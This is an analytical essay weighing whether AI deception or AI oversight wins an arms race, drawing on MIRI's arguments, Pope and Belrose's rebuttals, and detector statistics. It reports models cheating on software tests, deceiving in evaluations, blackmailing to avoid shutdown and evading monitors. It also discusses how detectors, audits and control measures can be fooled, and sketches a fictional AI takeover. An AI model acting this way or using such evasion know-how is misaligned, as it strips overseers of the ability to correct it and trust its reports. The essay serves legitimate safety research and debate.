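# Whether the arms race between AI oversight and AI deception favours deception

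## What oversight and deception mean here, and who counts as the attacker

AI oversight is the work of checking what an AI system does and correcting it. The overseer consists of the people, procedures and AI systems that do this work. AI deception occurs when a system causes false beliefs in its overseer and benefits from doing so. A system that would fail a check by behaving openly could gain by fooling it, and a deception that comes to light gives the overseer a reason to build a better check. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a continual cat-and-mouse game in which monitoring tools can themselves encourage deception aimed at monitors. One side can still pull ahead in an endless race, and researchers disagree about which side that is. Some of the disagreement comes from the debate's terms, which are borrowed from several fields and do not all fit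 well.

### Where oversight acts

According to *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), "human oversight" usually means people watching a system while it runs so they can catch failures and step in. The arms-race question needs a wider definition, because developers also shape a system before anyone uses it, and AI models now do much of the checking.

Oversight acts first in training. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic test, and it can only score what it sees. If the task is to fix a program, and tampering with the test raises the score as surely as fixing the program does, training makes tampering more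 likely. An overseer who mistakenly rewards a deception at this stage therefore teaches the model to repeat it. Developers also watch this stage for other dangers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning while the company hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

Before release, developers test the finished model by putting it in situations they design and recording what it does. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report that accompanies the model, that it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often went along with instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Such a result is useful only if the model behaves the same way in the test as it will after release. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that a good test should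 match real use in the kind and length of tasks, and it built new tests from failures it had already seen.

Once the model is in use, oversight takes the form of monitoring. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a system in which one model reads the actions and internal reasoning of OpenAI's coding agents and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. The monitoring happens after each session ends, so it can expose a harmful act but not stop it.

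Oversight gets harder as the capability gap (the difference in general ability between the system and its overseer) widens. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes Bowman and colleagues' 2022 definition of scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The same paper found no documented case of a leading lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the evidence on them is mostly experimental.

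### What counts as deception

In ordinary speech, deceiving someone requires intent. Researchers have no agreed way to establish whether a language model intends to deceive, so Chen and colleagues use a definition from the study of animal signals. A biologist can call a harmless fly's wasp-like stripes deceptive without asking what the fly intends.

Under this definition, a signal is deceptive when the receiver forms a belief that is out of line with the sender's own, the receiver's action is a rational response to that belief, and the action brings the sender an actual or potential gain. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test and signals to its reviewer that all tests pass. The reviewer comes to believe that the program works and approves it, and the approval raises the agent's reward.

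That last condition compares the receiver's belief with the sender's belief rather than with the facts, so, oddly, a system that is itself mistaken could deceive someone into believing the truth. It also requires someone to say what the system believes, which brings back some of the psychology the definition was meant to avoid. *Telling FIBS* (2026), an experimental paper on deception detectors, deals with this by eliciting the model's belief and checking whether its answer under pressure matches. One of its test sets uses politically sensitive questions, on which models from China often repeat their government's position. For the arms race, a simpler definition is enough, in which the overseer ends up believing something false and the system gains.

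Errors, unlike deception, are not systematically linked to gain. A model that invents a citation because it has no access to the real one has made a mistake (a hallucination), even if the invention happens to please the user. Chen and colleagues count a falsehood as deception when it works like a strategy, meaning that it becomes more likely as the gain from it increases, recurs reliably in similar situations, and measurably changes what the receiver believes and does. Researchers can test for all three without knowing the model's intentions, but only over many cases, so a single transcript will rarely show whether a false statement was a mistake or deception.

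The functional definition suits a discussion of training, because training that rewards false reports will produce more of them whether or not the model has anything like a wish to mislead. Its drawback is that it is broad enough to include sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, and can also include sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users to win their approval. An argument about one may fail for the other, because a sandbagging model generally has to detect the test, while a sycophantic model need not know it is being tested.

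### Detectors and their errors

A detector is any tool that flags suspected deception. Some detectors are language models that read transcripts. Others are probes, small classifiers that developers run on a model's internal activity. Typically the detector gives each case a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. The true positive rate is the share of deceptive cases that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of honest cases that do.

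Suppose a company monitors 10,000 sessions, 10 of which involve deception, with a detector that flags 90% of deceptive sessions and 1% of honest ones. The detector catches 9 of the 10 deceptive sessions but also flags about 100 of the 9,990 honest ones, so only about one in twelve alarms is real. The reviewers could raise the threshold to reduce their workload. That might cut the false alarms to 10, but the detector might then catch only 6 of the deceptive sessions and miss the other 4.

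Events this rare are plausible. Anthropic reported that one class of unwanted actions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. At that frequency, a detector with a 1% false positive rate raises at least a hundred false alarms for every real case. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), similarly notes that machine learning detectors in computer security need very low rates of both false alarms and misses. Anthropic also reported that its monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception and no evasion of oversight. How reassuring this is depends on the monitors' true positive rate for such deception, which is hard to measure without known real cases.

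Papers often summarise a detector's performance with AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive case above a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones that no monitoring team could use in practice. *Telling FIBS* compared probes with transcript-reading monitors on agents that carry out sabotage in the SHADE-Arena test environment, and found their AUROCs fairly close. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe on each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than any alternative, including a monitor built on the model Kimi K3 and the agent's self-report.

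A detector's error rate also varies with the type of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single all-purpose probe improved on earlier ones by 0.032 on this scale, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight gained 0.108. They also note that existing probes flag honest responses even in straightforward scenarios. An overseer who does not know what kind of deception to expect should plan on a gain closer to 0.032.

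### The offence-defence balance

The language of attack and defence comes from the study of war. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis set out to explain why states that only want to be left alone still end up in arms races. He started from the security dilemma, in which what makes one state safer often makes its neighbours less safe, and they respond. How badly this goes depends largely on whether offence or defence has the advantage, which for Jervis meant whether taking territory is easier than holding it.

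He separated two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces that already exist, it is better to strike first. The first question governs arms races. Suppose each side can restore its security for half of what the other has just spent. A build-up of $100 then leads to a response of $50, then one of $25, and the race slows. If restoring security instead costs 1.5 times what the other side spent, each round is larger than the last.

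Applied to AI, the offence-defence balance is mainly a question of how much an attacker must invest, relative to the defender, to reach a given chance of success. The investment may be computing power, staff time or intelligence. Rebecca Slayton, writing about computer attacks in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), argued that the balance makes sense only for specific operations with specific goals between specific adversaries, and that it must include what each side stands to gain as well as what it spends. If she is right, a finding about fooling a grader in training need not hold for a system that hides a plan through months of use.

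Much of the evidence on the balance between AI oversight and deception comes from computer security and attacks on machine-learning models. NIST's glossary defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that somebody could exploit. It can be a bug in a program or a careless rule about who may open a file.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a fix is available, usually because the defender does not yet know of the flaw. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

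An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, a faint pattern laid over a photograph of a panda makes an image classifier label it a gibbon. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect to tiny changes in a great many pixels, each in the most damaging direction, which add up to a large change in the output. The alteration can be visible, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out, as long as the right answer stays the same. Adversarial examples matter for oversight because the overseer's detectors are machine-learning models too.

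### Who attacks and who defends

By convention, the deceiver is the attacker. The overseer puts up defences, and the deceiver needs to find only one gap. Charrier and colleagues describe company networks in the same way, since a single point of failure is enough for a breach. AI control researchers also follow this convention, designing safeguards meant to hold even against a model that is trying to subvert them. The convention is reasonable because a long record of earlier catches doesn't help if one undetected act can do irreversible harm.

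But a deceiver also has something to hide, such as a goal, an ability or something it has done. This makes it the defender of a secret, and it has to get through every test, while the overseer needs to find the secret only once. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview lists secret keeping among the capabilities relevant to risk. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the company's system card for that model, reports that it still had its secret about 15% of the time after 100 turns of questioning, and that the older Claude Opus 4.6 kept its secret more often. The summary also reports that Mythos Preview, this time as the attacker, succeeded at covert sabotage in SHADE-Arena about 4% to 5% of the time under realistic conditions. Both rates are low, but whether they are low enough depends on what one success is worth to the deceiver and what one catch is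 worth to the overseer.

Those values depend on the situation, and people can change some of them. One success is enough for the deceiver if nobody can undo the harm, and one catch is enough for the overseer if somebody believes the alarm and acts on it. OpenAI acted on such catches when it paused internal deployment of a new model after a run of incidents and rebuilt its safeguards. A true alarm doesn't help the overseer if a tired reviewer dismisses it along with a hundred false ones. Having to pass every test is a heavy burden for the deceiver only if the tests differ enough that passing one doesn't guarantee passing the rest.

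The conventional roles best fit monitoring a deployed model, where a single act may matter a great deal. The reversed roles best fit testing before release, where the overseer picks the questions and can keep asking. Neither fits training very well, because training is a long series of graded attempts rather than a single moment of attack, and each attempt changes the model a little, whether its deception succeeds or is caught.

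Researchers hold three views of how the race ends. Some think deception wins, because every improvement in oversight raises the reward for deceiving the overseer and the more intelligent side comes out ahead. Others think the overseer wins, or at least can, because it has structural advantages that greater intelligence does not cancel. A third group thinks the outcome depends on conditions people can choose, including how much each side invests. Some researchers model the effect of investment with contest success functions, which calculate the attacker's expected success from the amounts the two sides invest.

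## The case that deception wins

The best-known defenders of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the control of advanced AI for two decades. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at almost every mental task. They argue that anyone who builds it with today's methods will lose control of it, and that everyone will then die. The part of their case that concerns oversight has five premises:

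1. The system has something to hide. Training gives it goals that its developers did not intend, and it would lose by revealing them.
2. Correction removes the deception that the overseer catches and leaves the rest.
3. Better concealment is within the system's reach, because the abilities that make it useful also make it good at deceiving.
4. The more intelligent side adapts faster, and past some point that side is the system.
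5. The overseer has to succeed every time, and one failure may be irreversible.

If all five hold, the overseer can catch deceptions for years and still lose in the end. Better oversight removes the clumsy deceptions early, when mistakes do little harm, but the ones it misses are still there when mistakes do great harm.

### Motive and selection

MIRI's introductory essay *The Problem* (2025) supports the first premise by comparing training with natural selection. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it produced a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until junk food appeared. Training favours behaviour that scores well, and a system could likewise acquire a different goal that happened to coincide with good scores. If developers then changed that goal, the system would be less likely to achieve it, so a system that plans well would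 treat the correction like any other obstacle, even without a survival instinct. While it was too weak to resist openly, it could hide the goal.

MIRI argues that developers who reject candidate systems for having dangerous-looking thoughts may drive such thoughts "underground", making later warning signs harder to spot. Suppose a model produces 100 deceptions in training, 80 of them clumsy and 20 subtle, and a monitor catches 90% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the subtle ones, for a total of 74. If correction removes exactly those 74, then 26 deceptions remain, 18 of them subtle. The same monitor would catch only about 9 of the 26, so its catch rate would fall from about three-quarters to about a third.

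The model doesn't become a better deceiver in this example, though. The subtle deceptions were there from the start, and the total number of deceptions fell by three-quarters. Deception gains an advantage only if correction makes subtle deception more common or pushes the model towards new kinds. Penalising clumsy lies might instead teach the model to be honest in general, in which case subtle lies should become rarer too.

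The survey *AI Deception* makes the stronger claim that work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) ends up speeding the development of the deception it was meant to prevent. In what it calls the "cyclic dilemma", mitigation acts as a selection pressure, and models evolve more covert deception in response. The survey states this in a diagram caption, without citations, and its main text argues for only part of it.

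One paper argues for part of this case, that monitors can encourage deception aimed at them, and cites experiments on training against detectors. It also reports that detectors are fragile under deliberate attack. Attackers evaded one kind of internal monitor in up to 89.2% of cases. Because they set out to beat the monitor, the figure shows that evasion is possible, but not that ordinary correction leads to it.

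The survey asserts without argument that the same holds for mitigation in general. Its list of mitigations includes filtering the training data, limiting which tools a model can use and running the model's code in a sealed-off environment. Filtering happens before the model learns anything, so no behaviour has yet been caught for selection to act on. Limits on tools could in principle reward a model for talking its way past them, but the survey doesn't make that argument. The same caption also asserts that developers cannot remove deception without damaging a model's core intelligence, and that the risk grows exponentially as models improve.

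One of the survey's figures could support either side. Monitoring of models' written reasoning found deception at a rate of 2.1% in OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking, against 4.8% in its predecessor o3. The survey counts this as a success for monitoring, and it may well be, but detected deception would also fall if deception had become harder to detect, as the cyclic dilemma predicts. The survey concludes that static defences will not be enough. This is a milder claim than "deception wins", because an overseer who keeps improving the defences might still succeed.

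### Security mindset

The premises about concealment and speed draw on computer security. In Yudkowsky's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017), a security professional explains why secure software is much harder to write than software that merely works. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, a random input has a 1 in 10^2300 chance of causing trouble, and at a billion random inputs a second the program would run properly until the end of the universe. But an attacker who understands the program can search for the bad inputs and may find one.

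A detector's good record on ordinary transcripts is a bit like a program's good record on random inputs, because those transcripts weren't selected to get past the detector. But if a model earns more reward when the detector doesn't flag its outputs, the training algorithm is in effect searching for outputs that won't be flagged.

Yudkowsky distinguishes ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking each one, from security mindset, which also means finding the assumptions a defence rests on and redesigning the system to need fewer of them. For example, a computer can be designed to check passwords without storing them. If a programmer instead encrypts a file and hides seven keys in seven places on a disk, an attacker who finds a way to read the whole disk gets all the keys at once.

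An overseer could make the same mistake by using several detectors that all rely on one assumption, such as that a model's written reasoning reflects what it is really doing. The dialogue's cautionary example is Mad-Eye Moody, a Harry Potter character who owns a roomful of Dark Detectors but still ends up locked in a trunk.

In *AI safety mindset* (2017), Yudkowsky applies the comparison to AI, where the designers may be dealing with something smarter than themselves. He concedes that the comparison is inexact, because a burglar is hostile from the start, whereas an AI system that turned out as intended would not be an adversary. But AI designers are worse off than security engineers in one way. The sequel to the dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, notes that someone building a simple internet service can mostly use software that others have already checked, while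 the builders of a very new kind of system have to invent their own precautions.

The 2025 book returns to computer security in a chapter called "A Cursed Problem". According to Kraus's (2025) review in the online publication Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, the chapter likens controlling superintelligence to three unforgiving kinds of engineering: space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Security defences must hold against every strange case an intelligent attacker might exploit. With superintelligence, the attacker could be the system the defences are meant to contain.

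MIRI expects AI systems to get better at deception as their general ability improves. It cites Anthropic's 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiment, in which a model with secret instructions kept them secret during evaluations and calculated, rather incompetently, when to lie. Researchers had planted the instructions, so the experiment is evidence that a model can deceive but little evidence that it would have a motive to. MIRI also warns against taking comfort from the incompetence, since the first systems to show a dangerous skill will tend to be bad at it. That is fair, but progress has not been steady, as Claude Mythos Preview kept its secret under long questioning less often than the older Claude Opus 4.6 did.

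MIRI suggests picturing a superintelligence as, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people and so get through about two centuries of thinking in a week. MIRI concedes that experiments would hold them up, so their work wouldn't speed up as much as their thinking. Deception has a similar bottleneck, because a system that never learns which of its lies were caught has to guess what the overseer notices, however fast it thinks.

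Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the contest to chess. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human, even without being able to predict its moves. The comparison works only if the two sides start roughly equal, because a weaker player with enough extra pieces can beat a stronger one. People who think the overseer has the advantage believe that access to the system's internal activity is like having many extra pieces.

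The premise that the smarter side adapts faster favours the deceiver only while the overseer's defences have flaws. Yudkowsky's security professional grants that against a system with no flaws, an attacker with an IQ of 160 gains nothing over a defender with an IQ of 140, because "it's not an arm-wrestling contest".

### One failure is enough

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of superintelligence into a time before, when the system is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and a time after. Engineers can test their ideas only in the time before, but the ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try" (quoted in Adler, *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

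*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that more testing beforehand would not remove the problem. Suppose a country is thinking of making a man called Bob its dictator, and first tries him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Tricking an AI system into believing that it had a real chance to seize power would not solve this, because a system that falls for the trick is less capable than the one developers are worried about. A system that has been told about a weapon is also in a different position from one that has built the weapon and understands it in detail.

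MIRI argues that finding out a system is dangerous does not make it safe. A cautious company may halt its project, but that does not stop a less cautious competitor. This is MIRI's answer to the argument that the deceiver has the harder task because it has to pass every test, while the overseer needs to find its secret only once.

Early detection and shutdown would seem to give the overseer several tries, but Yudkowsky and Soares's side replies that the shutdown scheme then has to work the first time it matters. Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks such schemes should add some robustness but wouldn't want to rely on them when the stakes are so high. His doubt seems reasonable. Engineers can rehearse a shutdown many times, unlike a superintelligence's choice about whether to betray them, but they cannot rehearse it against a system that is really able to prevent it.

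The risk of at least one failure grows with the number of things the overseer has to protect. MIRI argues that a superintelligence could prepare many routes to power at once and would need only one to work. Suppose the overseer has to protect ten domains, including computer networks, biology laboratories and the judgement of the people in charge, and that losing any one would be enough for a takeover. An overseer with a 95% chance of holding each domain has only about a 60% chance of holding all ten, if the outcomes are independent. At 99% per domain, the chance rises to about 90%.

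Layers of defence help within a domain. Three independent layers that each stop 80% of attacks would together let through fewer than 1 in 100. But the layers may not be independent, and a well-guarded laboratory does not protect a badly guarded network. The defender also usually has to obey the law, which an escaped AI system could ignore. The weak point of the many-domains argument is its assumption that success in any one domain is enough for a takeover. Many imagined takeovers require success in several domains, one after another, so the defender can stop them by successfully defending just one of them.

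Yudkowsky concludes from this that humanity should avoid facing a smarter adversary at all, rather than rely on much better detectors. He does favour some forms of oversight. In the 2017 dialogue he recommends that a system which discovers a new ability should wait for an operator's permission to use it, so that safety doesn't depend on the operator noticing trouble and pressing a stop button in time. But he thinks a system should never be searching for ways to hurt people, and that if one is, its designers have already made a mistake, even if clever defences block every way it finds. The book applies this reasoning to policy by calling for an international treaty to stop work on superintelligence. Adler notes that its authors would still like humanity to build superintelligence eventually, once researchers know how to direct its goals.

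### Which premises the critics reject

Kraus thinks the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. His objections concern four of the five premises.

Kraus disputes premise 1, that the system will have something to hide, because he doubts that alignment is so difficult. He argues that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, check its progress and add a clever test, whereas AI developers can do all of this and also have to sell useful products and comply with the law. He adds that AI systems might help with alignment research before they become dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system able to solve alignment by itself would already be too smart to trust, and that people cannot tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus is persuasive that unintended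 goals are not certain, but an engineer who pauses training to look for a hidden goal needs a way to detect it, so his objection partly relies on oversight working.

Kraus also argues that intelligence is not the same as power. The book tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that gets past its safeguards, steals a copy of its own weights, runs the copy unmonitored, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. If Sable had an 80% chance of succeeding at each of these five steps, it would complete all five about a third of the time, and better security at any step would lower the odds further. This argument challenges premise 5, that the overseer has to succeed every time. It is weaker if the system can retry after a failure or, as MIRI expects, follow several plans at once.

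Kraus also suggests having cheap, fast language models read everything a more capable system writes and remembers. If they could do this reliably, premise 3 would be false, because the system could no longer achieve better concealment. He also expects that billions of capable AI agents may exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and that some of them would resist any single agent's attempt to take over. That counts against premise 4, since the deceiver would no longer be the only side with machine intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the agents might collude with one another and leave people out. Kraus responds that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent widespread collusion.

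His last objection is also to premise 5, this time to the idea that the decisive failure comes without warning. He sees no clear reason to expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and systems strong enough to be a point of no return. Without such a break, developers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* similarly argues that experience with AI so far does not match the book's image of people climbing a ladder in the dark, with rewards on every rung and a bomb at the top that kills everyone.

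Kraus also finds Sable's world implausible. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet the company that built it does no real safety testing and there are no meaningful AI regulations. Real developers already test models for dishonesty before release, and OpenAI has paused a deployment after a series of incidents. So far people have been more alert to the danger than they are in the story, though Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this has all happened before any AI is powerful enough to overpower humanity.

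Kraus does not challenge premise 2, that correction leaves behind whatever the overseer failed to catch. This premise also depends least on superintelligence, so researchers can test it on existing models.

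## The case that the overseer has the advantage

MIRI's premise is that correction leaves behind whatever the overseer missed. AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose think that training a model is much more thorough than that. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, they argue that developers have more power over AI systems than any parent, employer or government has over people. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at only about 1%. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, disputes that figure in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

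### What training changes

People can only influence one another from the outside. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Scanners pick up little more than blood flow and coarse electrical activity, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the cells. So parents rely on examples, rewards and punishments, and children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents want. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), an earlier version of the argument, Belrose contrasts this outside influence with white-box access, the ability to read and change a model's weights and internal activity.

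Developers use this access whenever they train a model. They choose a measure of error, called the loss, and an algorithm calculates each weight's gradient, which is how quickly the loss would rise or fall as that weight increased. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times. With a step size of 0.1, a weight of 2.0 with a gradient of 0.5 becomes 2.0 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.95.

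Gradient descent takes into account everything inside the model that affected its output, including reasoning the model never shows. Belrose therefore considers it "almost impossible to trick". A secret plan to kill people takes up part of the network without improving the model's score, so training will probably break it up and use those weights for something that does. An employee punished for lying can become honest or just more careful. Belrose thinks a model can't choose between the two, because training changes the disposition that produced the lie.

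*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult*, an essay by the AI company Conjecture, gives a technical reason to doubt that a model could protect a hidden goal from training. The model might arrange for any large change to the goal to ruin its performance. But gradient descent uses only the effects of tiny changes to the current weights, so it would not avoid the drop in performance. It would change the goal, trigger the drop, and then train away the damage.

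This works well against a plan that lowers the model's score. But if some weights don't affect anything the model does in training, their gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves them unchanged. For this case, Belrose relies on training's tendency to favour the simplest solution that performs well. Byrnes points out that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it, but guesses that the brain edits desires much more crudely than gradient descent would. If so, the example is weak evidence about language models, but it matters for any future AI that learns more like a brain.

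MIRI is more worried about a hidden goal that helps the score, as when a model does its tasks well so that it will be released and can pursue the goal later. Training then puts little pressure on the model to lose the goal. Pope expects training not to produce such a model, because he thinks neural networks tend towards the shortest chain of computation that does the job, and reasoning from a hidden goal to the need to behave well makes the chain longer. The alignment researcher Sam Marks, in a comment on Byrnes's post, agrees that gradient descent makes useless thinking hard to preserve, but he doesn't think anyone understands these tendencies well enough to rule out a model that behaves well only while it is being watched.

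Marks also raises a problem that no such tendency can fix. Developers often base the loss on what looks good to a human grader, so training will strengthen any deception that the grader mistakes for good work. Marks adds that such deception could appear suddenly, because trying to trick the grader lowers the loss only once a model is good at it.

Pope's general advice is to avoid rewarding bad behaviour, though he admits this is not always easy. It is especially hard with deception, because a grader who has been fooled doesn't know which answers to stop rewarding. So white-box training can change a model's disposition, as Belrose claims, but the change can be for the worse.

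Belrose responds to the related objection that training only teaches a model to play a nicer character. Belrose says that internalising a goal roughly means continuing to pursue it in new situations, so whether a model has internalised a goal is a question about generalisation, which researchers already know a fair bit about. This makes the question easier to study, though the new situation that matters most is one where the model could get away with misbehaving.

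### Holding the weights without understanding them

After only skimming the essay, Nate Soares replied in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) that there is a huge gap between having a model's weights and understanding what is going on inside it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded as much in April 2025, writing that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" (quoted in Chicago Booth's *Can we break open AI’s black box*).

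Pope answered that Soares had missed his point, which was that optimisation works better with access to the weights than without it, even if the person running it has no idea how the model works. That is true, and developers optimise models this way every day. But here the access helps only with faults that show up in the loss. If a lie has already fooled the grader, somebody has to find it by other means, and looking inside the model is an obvious way to try. Soares's objection still applies to that search, and researchers have since run audits to measure how much the access helps.

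Byrnes suggests that everyone drop the terms "white box" and "black box" and agree on two facts. Developers can view and adjust every weight in a language model, and nobody can do the equivalent with even a mouse's brain. But it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why the model answered "apple" rather than "banana", whereas an aeroplane's designers could probably explain quickly why it pitches left in thin air.

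Soares expects people to understand how AI models work eventually, but too late. He thinks their research will reveal inefficiencies and ways to make a model more capable well before it shows them how to make the model safe. The first theory of how AI minds work may also fail when it matters. Newtonian mechanics passed many tests but turned out to be wrong at high energies. Physicists could revise it after finding the error, whereas people might not survive a similar error about AI.

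Optimists answer that if progress is gradual, nobody needs to get a theory right at the first attempt. Belrose shares the fear of a sudden jump in capability and thinks nearly all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from such a jump. Without one, Belrose and Kraus argue, each generation of models can help align the next. Much of the disagreement with Soares is therefore about the speed of AI progress rather than gradient descent.

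### Experiments that start again from zero

Developers can also run experiments on a model that nobody could run on a person. They control everything it sees, can test it in many simulated environments, and can reset it after each trial so it learns nothing from earlier ones. Pope adds that a model has no legal right to refuse and that even a large one costs far less to study than human subjects do.

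A deceptive model that forgets every interview is at a serious disadvantage. If it gives itself away in one interview out of 200, then 1,000 interviews have a better than 99% chance of exposing it, provided that the slips are independent and the interviewers recognise them. But if the model can reliably tell interviews from real use, further interviews will reveal no more than the first. Soares expects advanced systems to be able to do this, since a simulation differs from the real world in many ways.

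Byrnes doubts that the overseer's advantage will last, for a different reason. Today's language models do not change their weights while they think, but Byrnes expects the most powerful future AI to do so, much as a brain does. Even reading a newspaper would make such a system slightly different from the one its developers had tested. Controlling its inputs would also be less effective, because it could learn by thinking alone, as a person can work out something new about string theory while lying in bed.

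Belrose replied to both points under Byrnes's post, arguing that developers can let the system learn in different environments as part of the experiment. They can also cut its reasoning short, make it explain itself in plain language, or return it to an earlier state. These are real advantages, but much weaker than a perfect reset, because a test that includes a week of learning is weaker evidence about a system that has been learning for a year.

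Byrnes asked Pope and Belrose to agree in advance to disown the essay if developers train powerful AI in a meaningfully different way from current language models. Belrose refused, saying that the arguments hold for any system that developers align with white-box optimisation. Belrose has a point, because access to the weights would carry over to almost any neural network. But Byrnes does too, because the essay also uses the good behaviour of present models as evidence, and models trained differently might not behave as well.

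Marks has a similar worry that systems much smarter than any human will behave well in the laboratory, then be released into a world where their dealings with people and other AIs are hard to monitor. Pope and Belrose think that using each generation of AI to control the next can work indefinitely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting in the same discussion, says this works if each generation can ensure the next is truly aligned, but may fail if each can only get useful work out of the next while stopping it from doing damage. In that case, every model in the chain could be deceptive and still behave well until it got a task too hard for people to check.

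Byrnes would expect trouble even if control were technically easy, because some people won't use the method. Some will want an AI that pursues a goal relentlessly, and a few will leave the method out just to see what happens.

### Whether training is an adversary

Yudkowsky's security argument assumes an opponent who looks for holes in the defence. Pope thinks this is the wrong model for most alignment research, because there is usually no opponent while developers are training a system, and a misaligned AI that nobody has built yet cannot sabotage the research. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. But gradient descent does not adapt to defeat a training method, so one that produces a well-behaved AI 99% of the time will go on doing so.

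Pope accepts that real adversaries appear later on. Users try to trick models into breaking their rules, though in that case the attacker is the user, not the model. A misaligned AI would also be an adversary once it existed. Pope therefore wants researchers to focus on never creating one, rather than on building defences that could hold against any hostile intelligence, which are probably impossible. Yudkowsky has the same aim but thinks it is much harder to achieve than Pope does.

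Pope is right that gradient descent has no hostile intent, but it can still produce a model that fools the grader. A security engineer's habits are therefore somewhat useful to developers designing the grading, even when the model isn't an adversary. It is also hard to know when a model has become one. It may acquire a goal worth hiding halfway through a training run, and the loss may not show the change.

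A developer who trains 100 models with a method that works 99% of the time should expect one of them to turn out badly, and a great deal then depends on whether anyone notices.

### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Developers used reinforcement learning mostly as a light final step in training when Pope and Belrose wrote their essay. They have since relied on it far more heavily, which gave the optimists' case a harder test. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, was worried enough by the early results to write an internal memo about them in 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o1 deceived at high rates in evaluations, and most models of that period would blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

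In January 2026, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he was more optimistic about alignment than ever before. The main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one model tries to lure the model under test into misbehaving and another judges the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. Anthropic also added some training data and prompts aimed at agentic misalignment, which includes behaviour such as blackmail. The rate of agentic misalignment fell to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

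This supports the claim that developers can use fairly simple tools to correct a bad disposition once they have seen it. But a model that recognised the audit could pass it without having improved. Leike's team used white-box methods to estimate the effect of this evaluation awareness (a model's ability to tell that it is being tested), and removed a dataset that was causing much of this awareness. Opus 4.5 ended up much less aware of tests and much less misaligned. If earlier progress had come mostly from spotting the test, a less aware model should have looked worse. Anthropic will have changed other things between models too, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is better evidence than a good audit score alone.

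There have been setbacks since, such as Claude Mythos 5.1's weaker honesty under pressure. Leike also says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what models produce. Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on supervising tasks that are both hard to do and hard to grade. Leike hopes to build an AI that does alignment research about as well as people do, check its work while people can still follow it, and then let it work on aligning superintelligence. One reader objected that human science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same ones.

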